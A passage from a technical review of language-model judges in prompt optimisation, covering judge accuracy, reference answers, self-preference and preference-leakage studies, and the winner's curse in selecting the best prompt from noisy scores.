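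3. PDO sets aside rivals that the first duellist already beats clearly. It draws again for the rest and picks the one with the highest drawn chance of winning.
4. The judge compares the two prompts' answers, in random order, and PDO updates the counts.

The random draws sometimes select prompts that have had few duels, but most of the budget goes to strong prompts whose order is still unsettled. PDO also mutates the top prompts to find new ones outside the starting pool. At rounds 10 and 20, a language model writes ten variants of the top prompts, changing the wording or adding invented worked examples, and PDO drops the ten lowest-scoring prompts. Mutation significantly raised accuracy on 8 of 16 tasks, including Web of Lies, where it rose from 91.9% to 97.9%.

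The 16 tasks came from BIG-bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems with answer keys. The search did not use the keys, but the final scores were based on them, so a judge's preferences could not inflate the scores. Wu and colleagues report that PDO did better than the other label-free methods on 13 of the 16 tasks when Llama-3.3-70B was both the task model and the search judge.

Geometric, where the task model has to name the shape that a string of drawing commands would produce, was one of the exceptions. PDO's prompts scored 59.8% and SPO's scored 65.0%, but this 5-point difference was smaller than the spread of about 7 points that Wu and colleagues give for each method. When they instead used labelled development examples to choose from PDO's pool of prompts, the chosen prompts scored 71.2%. PDO had therefore generated better prompts than the ones it returned, but the judge had failed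 to identify them.

### How the judge changed the result on Geometric

Wu and colleagues then tested the judge on questions where the two prompts led to different answers. These are the shares of cases in which it chose the correct one:

| Task | Llama-3.3-70B as search judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as search judge |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Tracking-7 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Web of Lies | 0.85 | 0.99 |

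Tracking-7 involves following seven objects through a series of swaps, and Web of Lies involves deciding whether the last person in a chain of accusations is telling the truth. Llama judged both well but did little better than chance on Geometric. Claude, a stronger model than both the Llama judge and the Llama task model, was a better judge than Llama on all three.

A judge accuracy of 0.59 makes it hard to tell which prompt is better. Suppose the judge picks the right answer with probability a, whichever prompt produced it. On questions that only one of the two prompts gets right, the better prompt's lead in duels won is its lead in right answers multiplied by 2a − 1. That factor is 0.18 for Llama on Geometric and 0.74 for Claude. The number of duels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so Llama would need about 17 times as many duels as Claude, more than PDO's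 budget allowed.

Wu and colleagues ran PDO on a fixed pool of 20 prompts with a simulated perfect judge, and the best prompt was in the lead by round 4. With Llama as the judge, the leading prompt rose to second best in the pool on Tracking-7 but stayed around sixth to eighth on Geometric. When Claude replaced Llama as the search judge, PDO's prompts for Geometric scored higher than SPO's at every judge budget that Wu and colleagues plotted. This is good evidence that the weaker judge had been limiting PDO's results, but the comparison with SPO would be fair only if SPO also had Claude as its judge.

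Duels in which both prompts give the same answer add another kind of noise, because the judge then has to choose the better reasoning, which it does less reliably. Wu and colleagues found that progress was often steadier when such a duel counted as 0.7 of a win for the prompt the judge preferred and 0.3 for the other, instead of 1 and 0.

A judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones doesn't guarantee a better search. In a small trial, Chen and colleagues let judges decide which changes to an agent's instructions to keep. On factual questions, a judge that had passed their test of telling right answers from wrong ones accepted no harmful changes, but it rejected 44% of the helpful ones. The final instructions scored 82.5%, compared with 87.5% for random decisions and 90.8% for decisions based on an answer key. On maths, the instructions chosen by a judge that had failed the test scored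 23.8%, compared with 35.0% for random decisions. With only two or three runs per condition, the judges' errors are more informative than the exact scores.

### A reference answer compared with a stronger judge

A reference answer changes the judge's job from solving the problem to comparing two texts. This can matter more than a large difference in capability. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, computed the answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells from a database of 45,441 device records. Three judges graded 4,530 answers from six systems. Their agreement with the computed answers, as Cohen's kappa, was:

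| Judge | With the answer key | With retrieved passages | Question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Both small judges agreed more closely with the truth when they had the answer key than Opus did without it. Without the key, judges lacked information as much as skill, because many of the questions asked for a median or a count over a large body of papers, which no judge could work out from eight retrieved passages.

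But the small judges' advantage did not carry over to ranking the six systems. Qwen3-14B with the key and Opus without it both had a Kendall's tau of 0.73, while Opus with the key ranked all six correctly. Without the key, both Qwen judges gave first place to the worst system, which answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time. Without the key, Opus passed 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database, but only 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched the text. It therefore put the database system's accuracy at 66.4% when the true figure was 52.6%.

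Krumdick and colleagues found that a weaker judge with expert-written references can outperform a stronger judge without them. On the questions each judge had failed, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with a reference, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o without one and 0.83 for GPT-4o with one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also found that matching answers to a reference was significantly more accurate than judging without one, and that the grading method affected the rankings of leading models.

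A stronger judge still helps when the judge has a reference answer but must make fine distinctions. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), two judges with access to the correct answers graded 330 responses as correct, incomplete or incorrect. When correct and incomplete counted as the same grade, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with a human 84.4% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83.9%. When they counted as different grades, agreement was 54.2% for Llama and 68.7% for Claude. Two versions of a prompt often differ in just this way, with one producing slightly more complete answers.

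A strong model can also write the references for a weaker judge. Subramanian tested 14 cheap "decision models", which generate no text and only return probabilities for set questions about a text. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference per question, and the decision model only had to judge whether an answer's final result agreed with it. The references raised the weakest model, Kev-4B, from 66.6% to 88.0% on JudgeBench. Eleven of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5 with reasoning. This method suits prompt optimisation because every candidate prompt is tested on the same questions, so the references can be reused.

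The references have to be right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 references supplied with MT-Bench's 40 maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Letting GPT-4o use its own unchecked answers as references lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't answer. Model-written references can also help if someone has checked them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa across five judges was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, 0.46 with no references and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. Checking a model's answers is usually less work than writing new ones, so verified model answers are a reasonable choice when experts are scarce.

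References are less useful when a question has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919 on HaluEval QA, where each question has one right answer. On FRANK, a test of factual errors in summaries, the reference was just one acceptable summary. A judge given that reference instead of the source article scored 0.552, compared with 0.565 when it had neither, because the reference led it to mark correct sentences as errors. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) warns of the same problem when judges check the values a model passes to software tools, since a reference naming one correct value can lead a judge to reject another.

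On tasks such as chat and summarisation, agreement between judges is weak evidence that a reference answer has improved their judgement. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that references raised the average agreement among 11 open models from 76.6% to 81.4% on sets that included both tasks. Some of that increase may come from better judgement, but judges will also agree when they miss the same things. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges relying on references alone inherit the references' gaps.

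### Hard tasks and strong task models

A stronger judge helps most on problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, as both solvers and judges. On medium maths problems, judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve problems. On hard ones, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65. JudgeBench scores from late 2026 show that newer judges can handle many problems that GPT-4o could not. Some tasks are still too hard for them, as the solar-cell questions were for Opus 5.5.

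How many errors a judge catches also depends on the strength of the task model. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, which is harder to fault than the contradictions common in weak models' answers. So a judge that worked well for one task model may fail on a newer one. The judge may also be no more accurate than the newer model, in which case the limit that Dorner and colleagues found on how many trusted labels a judge can save will apply.

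A stronger judge may not help. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the far weaker Qwen2.5-7B were almost equally useful for filtering out a strong model's wrong answers, because neither caught many of them.

### Cost and changing versions

Strong judges are expensive when a search calls them thousands of times. In Subramanian's comparison, scoring 16 answers to a question cost $0.1308 with Opus 5.5 and $0.0827 with GPT-5.6, both with reasoning. A GPT-5.6 reference plus 16 calls to a decision model called Jev cost $0.0051. At those rates, scoring 50 candidate prompts on 300 validation examples each would cost about $123 with Opus and less than $5 with Jev, if the answers were of similar length.

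Another way to save money is to send only the doubtful cases to the expensive judge. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can recognise good instruction-following, passing 17% of cases from a decision model to Opus matched the 91.7% accuracy of using Opus for everything. The savings are smallest on the tasks where a strong judge is most useful. On JudgeBench, for example, passing on 60% of cases gave 92.3% accuracy, still below the 94.4% for Opus alone.

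Providers of hosted models can also change the model behind a name or withdraw it. Subramanian could not tell from the API which tier of GPT-5.6 had done the judging, and had to assume one to calculate the price. When Han and colleagues graded 300 answers a second time, at least 97.3% of the verdicts stayed the same, but that only measures the stability of one version over a short period.

If a hosted judge changes partway through a comparison, the starting prompt and the optimised prompt may in effect have different judges. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this, since researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later. Han and colleagues ran both Qwen judges on a single consumer graphics card, but those judges also did worst without the answer key.

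## Self-preference when the judge is related to a model under test

The strongest judge available to a research team often comes from the same developer as one of the models being compared, and sometimes it is the same model. Such a judge may rate that model's outputs higher than they deserve. This self-preference is hard to measure, because a model that picks its own answer nine times out of ten may be biased or may have written the better answer that often.

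Panickssery, Bowman and Feng published tests on news summaries in 2024. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models in these tests could recognise their own summaries and favoured them. Better recognition was associated with stronger preference, and fine-tuning increased both. Much of the later research responds to these tests, mostly by examining how much of that preference was justified by the summaries' quality.

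### Raw win rates

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge ranks its own answer above a competitor's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this measure can be. Eight recent models answered 620 questions that US doctors had submitted to a medical question-answering platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

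| Judge | Own answer placed above a competitor's | Places higher than the other judges put it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Opus has the highest win rate in the table, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest, so most of that rate was deserved. Qwen 3.8 27B's win rate suggests no bias, yet it ranked its own weak answers a little higher than the other judges did. The average shift across the eight judges was 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

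This comparison holds the answer fixed, so its quality cancels out. But the other judges' answers were also being ranked, and a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the rest down. If all eight judges were equally biased, a measured shift of 1.22 places would mean each raised its own answer by only about 1.07. A judge may also be right when it disagrees with the other seven. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared, so the paper shows that the judges consistently disagreed, but not which of them were wrong.

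### Human labels

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used human preferences to separate deserved wins from undeserved ones. With such labels, researchers can count how often a judge wrongly favours each side. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, such as Vicuna. The rate at which GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people preferred the other one was 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate of the opposite error.

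*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference among judges for answers from their own model family. Three models answered the same questions, and the analysis controlled for how humans assessed each answer and for the assessment shared by judges from other families. The remaining preference for a judge's own family ranged from −0.035 to +0.028 standard deviations, no more than chance would produce.

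Human labels are also noisy. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of family preference, two trained annotators compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on only 266. A small bias in the judge is hard to see against that much disagreement.

### Tasks with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used answer keys to check whether judges were right to prefer their own answers. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged their own answers against those of seven fixed competitors on maths problems, factual questions and short programs. The judges saw each pair in both orders. When exactly one answer in a pair was right, a judge's choice of its own answer counted as legitimate if that answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

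When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually right. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer in such a pair. But when its own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. If its answer is right in 96 pairs out of 100, and it chooses its own answer in all of those and in 86% of the other four, then about 96.5% of the times it chooses its own answer, that answer is right.

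Harmful self-preference therefore occurs mostly on questions that the judge gets wrong. Stronger models got fewer questions wrong, but on maths and factual questions they were more likely than weaker models to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that decide separately whether an output meets each item on a checklist. They measured how often a judge passed items that an output had really failed, then divided the judge's rate on its own outputs by its average rate on unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

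IFEval tests instructions that code can check, such as a ban on commas. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1 on it, but the excess was statistically clear for only two. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test where each checklist item was a software test, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, correct on 97% of the items. Its error rate on other models' programs must therefore have been very low, and 20 times that rate may still move a score by only a few points.

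### Labels from uninvolved models

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so some researchers instead use the votes of models outside the comparison. Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B choose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's. They counted Llama's choice of its own summary as unjustified when a majority of three models from other families preferred GPT-3.5's, and they checked 283 of the majority verdicts by hand. These votes should not contain Llama's self-preference, but they can contain biases that many models share, such as a preference for long answers.

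Pombal and colleagues used a vote of five models as the reference on HealthBench, a test of medical chat with checklists written by people. To correct for each judge's general strictness, they also subtracted the average gap between its scores and the vote. After this correction, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, while Llama 4 Maverick underrated itself by 0.2. The five models included one from each judge's own family, which probably hid some of the bias. When they left out the OpenAI model, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to about 1.7.

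### A judge's own mistakes and other models' mistakes

An answer key can show that a judge chose its own wrong answer, but not that it did so because the answer was its own. The judge had answered that question incorrectly, so it might have accepted a wrong answer from any model.

Roytburg and colleagues test for this by replacing the judge's own answer with another model's. They choose questions on which both answers lost to the same better answer. They measure self-preference as the probability that the judge picks its own answer over the better one, minus the probability that it picks the substitute over the better one.

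They applied the test to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including those of Chen and colleagues and of Panickssery and colleagues. About 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. Results varied a good deal between models:

| Judge and test | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess over the substitute | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
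| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 43.2% | 0.9 points | 123 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points | 324 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

On the news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's, the opposite of self-preference. This is weaker evidence than the results with answer keys, because GPT-5, from the same developer, decided which summaries were inferior. The maths result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 questions, because a strong model makes few mistakes.

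The substitution test explains why a judge accepts its own mistakes, but the effect it removes can still distort a ranking. Suppose the judge and another model each answer 70% of questions correctly, and the judge passes every right answer. It also passes half of the wrong answers to questions it can't solve and a tenth of the wrong answers to questions it can. All the judge's own mistakes are on questions it can't solve, so it scores 70 + 15 = 85%. If only half of the other model's mistakes are on those questions, that model scores 70 + 7.5 + 1.5 = 79%. The judge therefore scores itself 6 points higher without favouring its own text.

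Pombal and colleagues found a preference that this kind of overlap does not explain. On HealthBench items that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed according to the reference vote, GPT-5 was 1.46 times as likely to pass its own output as Claude's.

### Preference for related models

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour models from their own family when they never score their own outputs. Judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders.

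Awuni and colleagues compared the support that a family's answers received from their own family's judge with the support that the same answers received from the other judges. Support from the family's own judge was higher by 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Subtracting a judge's average support for the other families from its support for its own mostly measures the quality of the answers. That calculation makes Qwen look strongly biased, at 16.0 points, and Yi unbiased, at −0.4, mostly because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest.

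Adding the human labels to the analysis did not reduce the effect. The true preference may be larger than these figures. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and Awuni and colleagues counted each reversal as a tie, which hides any family preference in those pairs.

Other studies have found smaller effects or none. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used much the same calculation and found that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own model families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge marked its family down by 2.8. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with a panel of leading models as judges, found no strong pattern. The effect depends on the judge and the task, so there is no standard amount to subtract from a published score, and a null result with one set of judges doesn't show that another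 set is free of self-preference.

### Length, familiarity and self-recognition

Pombal and colleagues tested three possible causes of self-preference. On HealthBench and LiveCodeBench, it increased with output length, perhaps because mistakes are harder to find in long answers.

Familiarity means how predictable a text is to the judge, measured by the probability the judge assigns to each successive word or part of a word. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own outputs the same as equally predictable outputs from other models. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to the judges, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, though only 1.03 on HealthBench. The less predictable outputs included too few of the judges' own for a reliable comparison.

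Awuni and colleagues found a larger role for familiarity. Judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per word or word-part that they gave other text. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, but the remaining effect was still significant. Neither result proves that familiarity causes the bias, since the same qualities may make a text both more predictable to a judge and more highly rated.

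To test self-recognition, Pombal and colleagues asked judges to predict which outputs were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it claimed and 0.72 for those it didn't claim. This appears to strongly support the explanation that Panickssery and colleagues proposed, though judges may instead be more inclined to claim outputs that they already think are good.

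Hiding the models' names gives little protection against self-preference, because judges don't need to know who wrote an answer to favour it. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Li and colleagues found that judges favoured the outputs of models trained on the judges' own text, even though they could not reliably identify those outputs. The outputs carried recognisable traits, since a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell three such models apart 82.4% of the time. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut the bias from 17.5% to 9.0% for one pair of judges.

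### What a related judge does to a prompt comparison

These studies mostly compare different models, while a prompt-optimisation study often runs one model under two prompts. How much the judge's biases on the two sets of answers cancel out depends on which part of the study the judge is related to.

| The judge is related to | The bias mostly cancels when | The bias can favour one side when |
|---|---|---|
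| The task model | One task model answers under both prompts, in a similar style | The methods use different task models, or one prompt changes the style |
| The optimiser model | The same model wrote both prompts | A person wrote the starting prompt, or two different models wrote the prompts |
| The source of the worked examples | Both prompts have examples from that source | Only one prompt has such examples |

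If the judge is related to the task model, it may be lenient towards the answers under both prompts. This inflates both scores but not the gain, and in pass/fail grading it can make the gain look smaller. The judge in the earlier example, which passed 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, reported a true gain of 5 points as 3.5. If self-preference led it to pass 30% of wrong answers under both prompts, the reported gain would fall to 3.0.

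Self-preference does not cancel out if the new prompt changes how familiar the answers look to the judge. An instruction to reply in three terse lines moves the answers away from the task model's usual style, so a related judge may favour them less, and the reported gain would be too small. An instruction that brings the answers closer to the judge's own style would make the reported gain too large.

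Comparisons between task models are more vulnerable to self-preference. For example, Xiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a comparison of GPT-4o-mini with larger models. In a close comparison of this kind, a family preference as large as the one Awuni and colleagues measured could determine which model scores higher.

### When the judge is related to the prompt writer

A judge's relation to the optimiser model is easier to overlook, because the optimiser writes none of the answers. However, it writes the instructions, which may specify the headings, caveats or order of points that it would use itself. A judge from the same family may score answers with those features higher. The usual starting prompt is a plain sentence written by a person, so only the optimised prompt has this advantage, and the bias adds to the reported gain.

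Self-preference can also affect a comparison of optimiser models. If judges favour prompts written by related models, using GPT-5 as the judge would bias a ranking of Biddulph and Carroll's three prompt-writing models towards GPT-5.2. When two search methods use the same optimiser model, most of the effect should cancel, unless one method rewrites the prompt more heavily.

No published study seems to have measured this effect. The closest evidence is on preference leakage, Li and colleagues' name for a judge's bias towards models trained on data from the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers and had the large models judge the copies against each other.

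Their leakage score measures how far the related judge's win rate for a copy is above the average of the two judges' win rates, as a share of that average. If the average is 50%, a score of 23.6% means that the related judge gives the copy a win rate of 61.8% and the other judge gives it 38.2%. With copies of Mistral 7B, and GPT-4o and Gemini as the two sources, the scores were:

| How the judge or its relative influenced the copy | Leakage score |
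|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote the training answers | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote the training answers | 2.8% |
| The judge chose between pairs of answers used in training | 5.2% |
| The judge wrote four worked examples for the prompt | −2.7% |

The effect was far from universal. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two sources, the average score was −0.1% for Mistral 7B and 1.7% for Qwen 2.5 14B.

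Instructions probably pass on less of the writer's style than 30,000 training answers do, because the task model still chooses the words. But style and format accounted for a large part of the leakage in the rewriting test, and an optimised prompt can specify both. It is unclear from the published results which consideration matters more.

Prompt-optimisation studies have checked similar questions. *ConceptMix++* (2025), which optimises prompts for image generators, used an unrelated model instead of GPT-4o as the judge during the search and kept GPT-4o for the final scores. The gains were nearly identical, so they did not depend on using one judge for both jobs. Wu and colleagues had judges from other model families re-score their optimiser's outputs, and the optimiser kept its lead over SPO. Neither check isolates the effect of the relation between the judge and the prompt writer. *Exploiting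 LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) studies how prompts transfer between judges and leaves the interaction between model families to future work.

A fairly small experiment could measure it. Two optimiser models from different families, X and Y, would each write prompts for the same task model, starting from the same prompt and using a search judge unrelated to either. X and Y would then both score all the answers. Write M(X, Y) for the average score that judge X gives to answers produced under Y's prompts. The bias towards a judge's own prompts is

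L = ½ { [M(X, X) − M(X, Y)] − [M(Y, X) − M(Y, Y)] }.

Each bracket is the score of X's prompts minus the score of Y's under one judge. A judge's general strictness cancels within each bracket. Any real difference in quality cancels between the brackets, provided the judges are equally good at separating good answers from bad. If each judge adds 2 points to answers produced under its own prompts, L is 2. The experiment would need several prompts from each writer, because a quirk of a single prompt could otherwise be mistaken for a family effect.

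### When the judge is related to the source of examples

MIPROv2 takes worked examples from the system's own successful runs, so a judge related to the task model is also related to the source of the examples. The Prompt Duel Optimizer can have a language model invent its examples. In both cases, the task model may copy the examples' style, and a judge from the same family as the model that produced them may reward that style.

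The −2.7% in the leakage table is reassuring on this point, but it comes from one pair of sources and four examples per prompt. Li and colleagues drew those examples from the sources' answers without a search, whereas an optimiser keeps the examples that raise the judge's score and so could select the ones a related judge favours. The risk is greatest when a prompt with examples is compared with one without, because only the first gives the model anything to copy.

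### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to use a judge unrelated to the task model, the optimiser model and the source of the examples. If these come from three model families, few strong candidates may remain. Developers also seldom disclose whose outputs they trained on, so models with different names may still be related. When no unrelated judge is good enough at the task, all the methods compared should at least be related to the judge in the same way, for example by using the same optimiser model.

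Using a panel of judges reduces the bias. If one of four judges favours a model family by 6.7 points, the average lift that Awuni and colleagues found, and the other three are neutral, the panel's average is off by about 1.7 points. But when one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel that represented all four families equally.

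On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced GPT-5's advantage on its own outputs, measured as a ratio, from 20 to about 4. On IFEval the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. Judges from different families also made some of the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove when most of the judges share them.

The evidence on whether longer reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed. In the answer-key study, Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The rate was lowest for models trained to reason at length, but these were trained separately, so the length of the reasoning may not be the only cause. Roytburg and colleagues applied their substitution test to judges that reasoned step by step and found inconsistent results, with more self-preference in some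 Qwen models.

Pombal and colleagues found that reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 at high reasoning effort, while its accuracy as a judge rose from 84% to 92%. Reasoning may help a judge catch mistakes in general, including its own, but still raise the ratio if it helps more with other models' mistakes. Longer reasoning is worth using for accuracy, but it doesn't make a related judge neutral.

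In Barzdukas and colleagues' tests, a prompt that warned Llama 3.1 8B about self-preference corrected none of its unjustified choices and changed most of its correct ones. Steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations while it judges, had more effect. The numbers are derived from the difference between the model's activations in biased and unbiased cases. One version reversed 97% of the unjustified choices, but it also reversed 87% of the choices where Llama's own summary was better, so the judge had mostly stopped choosing its own summaries regardless of their quality. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so it isn't available for most commercial judges.

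## How the search favours the judge's mistakes

An unreliable judge does more damage in a prompt search than in a single comparison, because the search scores many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one. That prompt may be the best, but it may also have scored well by chance on the validation tasks, or its answers may have features that the judge overrates.

### Choosing the best of several noisy scores

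Suppose an optimiser has seven equally good prompts, including the starting prompt, and tests each on 24 validation tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each prompt's scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.29. The standard error of a prompt's average score is then 0.29 / √24 = 0.059.

Each average is as likely to be too high as too low, but the optimiser keeps the highest of the seven. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of seven is on average 1.35 standard errors above the true value, which is about 1.35 × 0.059 = 0.08. The starting prompt's score is right on average, so the reported gain is about 0.08 even though no prompt is better than the starting one.

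Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a result that also covers prompts of different quality. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and e the standard error of the measured ones. Let κ be the average value of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of candidates. On average the winner's score is too high by

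κ × e² / √(s² + e²).

κ is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.35 for 7 and 1.77 for 16. If the prompts are equally good, s is zero and the formula gives the 0.08 from the example. If the true scores instead had a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner's measured score would be 0.105 above the average candidate's. Of that gap, 0.044 would be a real difference and 0.061 would be luck.

Adding validation tasks reduces the overestimate faster than adding candidates increases it. Quadrupling the candidates from 4 to 16 raises κ by about 70%, while quadrupling the tasks halves e. With 300 validation tasks, as in GEPA's HotpotQA run, the best of the seven equal prompts would score only about 0.02 too high.

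A judge that gives the same answer different scores each time it grades it adds to e. Optimisers usually test every candidate on the same tasks, which reduces the inflation of the gain, because only noise that differs between prompts contributes to it.

### How far validation scores overstate the gain

Hu and Tang measured the effect in GEPA and MIPROv2 on three tasks with fixed scoring rules, so no judge added errors of its own. TREC involves sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, Banking77 involves sorting bank customers' queries, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. Qwen3.5-4B was the task model. After each search, Hu and Tang scored the chosen prompt on 600 held-out questions. These are GEPA's average gains, in percentage points, when it had only 16 validation questions:

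| Task | Gain on validation questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points, but the larger set used up the budget. In a longer run, GEPA found 9 candidates with 256 questions and 91 with 16, and its held-out gains were no better with the larger set. MIPROv2, which searches a largely fixed set of instructions, did benefit from the larger set. Its held-out gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16.

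The overstatement is proportionally largest when the starting prompt is already good. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompt, again with 16 validation questions. The further gains on both TREC and Banking77 were 25.0 points on the validation questions, but only 1.6 and 4.1 points on held-out data.

In separate experiments where Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first were real improvements. A search therefore tests many harmful changes, and some of them look good by chance. A rewrite that truly lowers the score by one standard error of the measured difference still looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors.

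Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found smaller effects on MMLU-Pro. The best prompt's score on the questions used to select it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference. Part of that difference is the winner's real advantage, because the reference is close to a plain average over the shortlisted prompts. The same score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than when they chose the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten splits. That gap could still change a conclusion. In one search for GLM-4, the winner scored 25.7% on the questions used to select it, above the default prompt's 25.5%, but 24.8% on the split-half measure.

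### The chance baseline

Researchers who compare several optimisers often report the best of the finished prompts, which is another selection from noisy scores. It happens on the test set itself, so the test set no longer counts as held-out for that choice. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, calculate how large the best gain would be on average if no prompt were better than the starting one. They call this the chance baseline and obtain it from predictions they already have:

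1. They draw a new test set at random from the existing one, allowing repeats.
2. On this set, they calculate every prompt's gain over the starting prompt.
3. From each gain they subtract the gain that the same prompt had on the original test set. This centres every prompt's gain on zero.
4. They record the largest of the resulting gains.
5. They do this 4,000 times and average the recorded values.

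All the prompts share the same random draws, so the calculation keeps the correlations between their scores. Marchenko and Somov applied it to gains on the worst-scoring group within each benchmark. On CivilComments, where the model has to recognise toxic comments, the comments are grouped by which of eight identities they mention. People had labelled all the examples, so there was no judge here either.

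| Benchmark | Prompts compared | Best gain | Chance baseline | Share of draws in which chance did as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 74% |
| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | 0.034 | 0.019 | 13% |
| MultiNLI (contradictions between sentences) | 33 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 1.4% |

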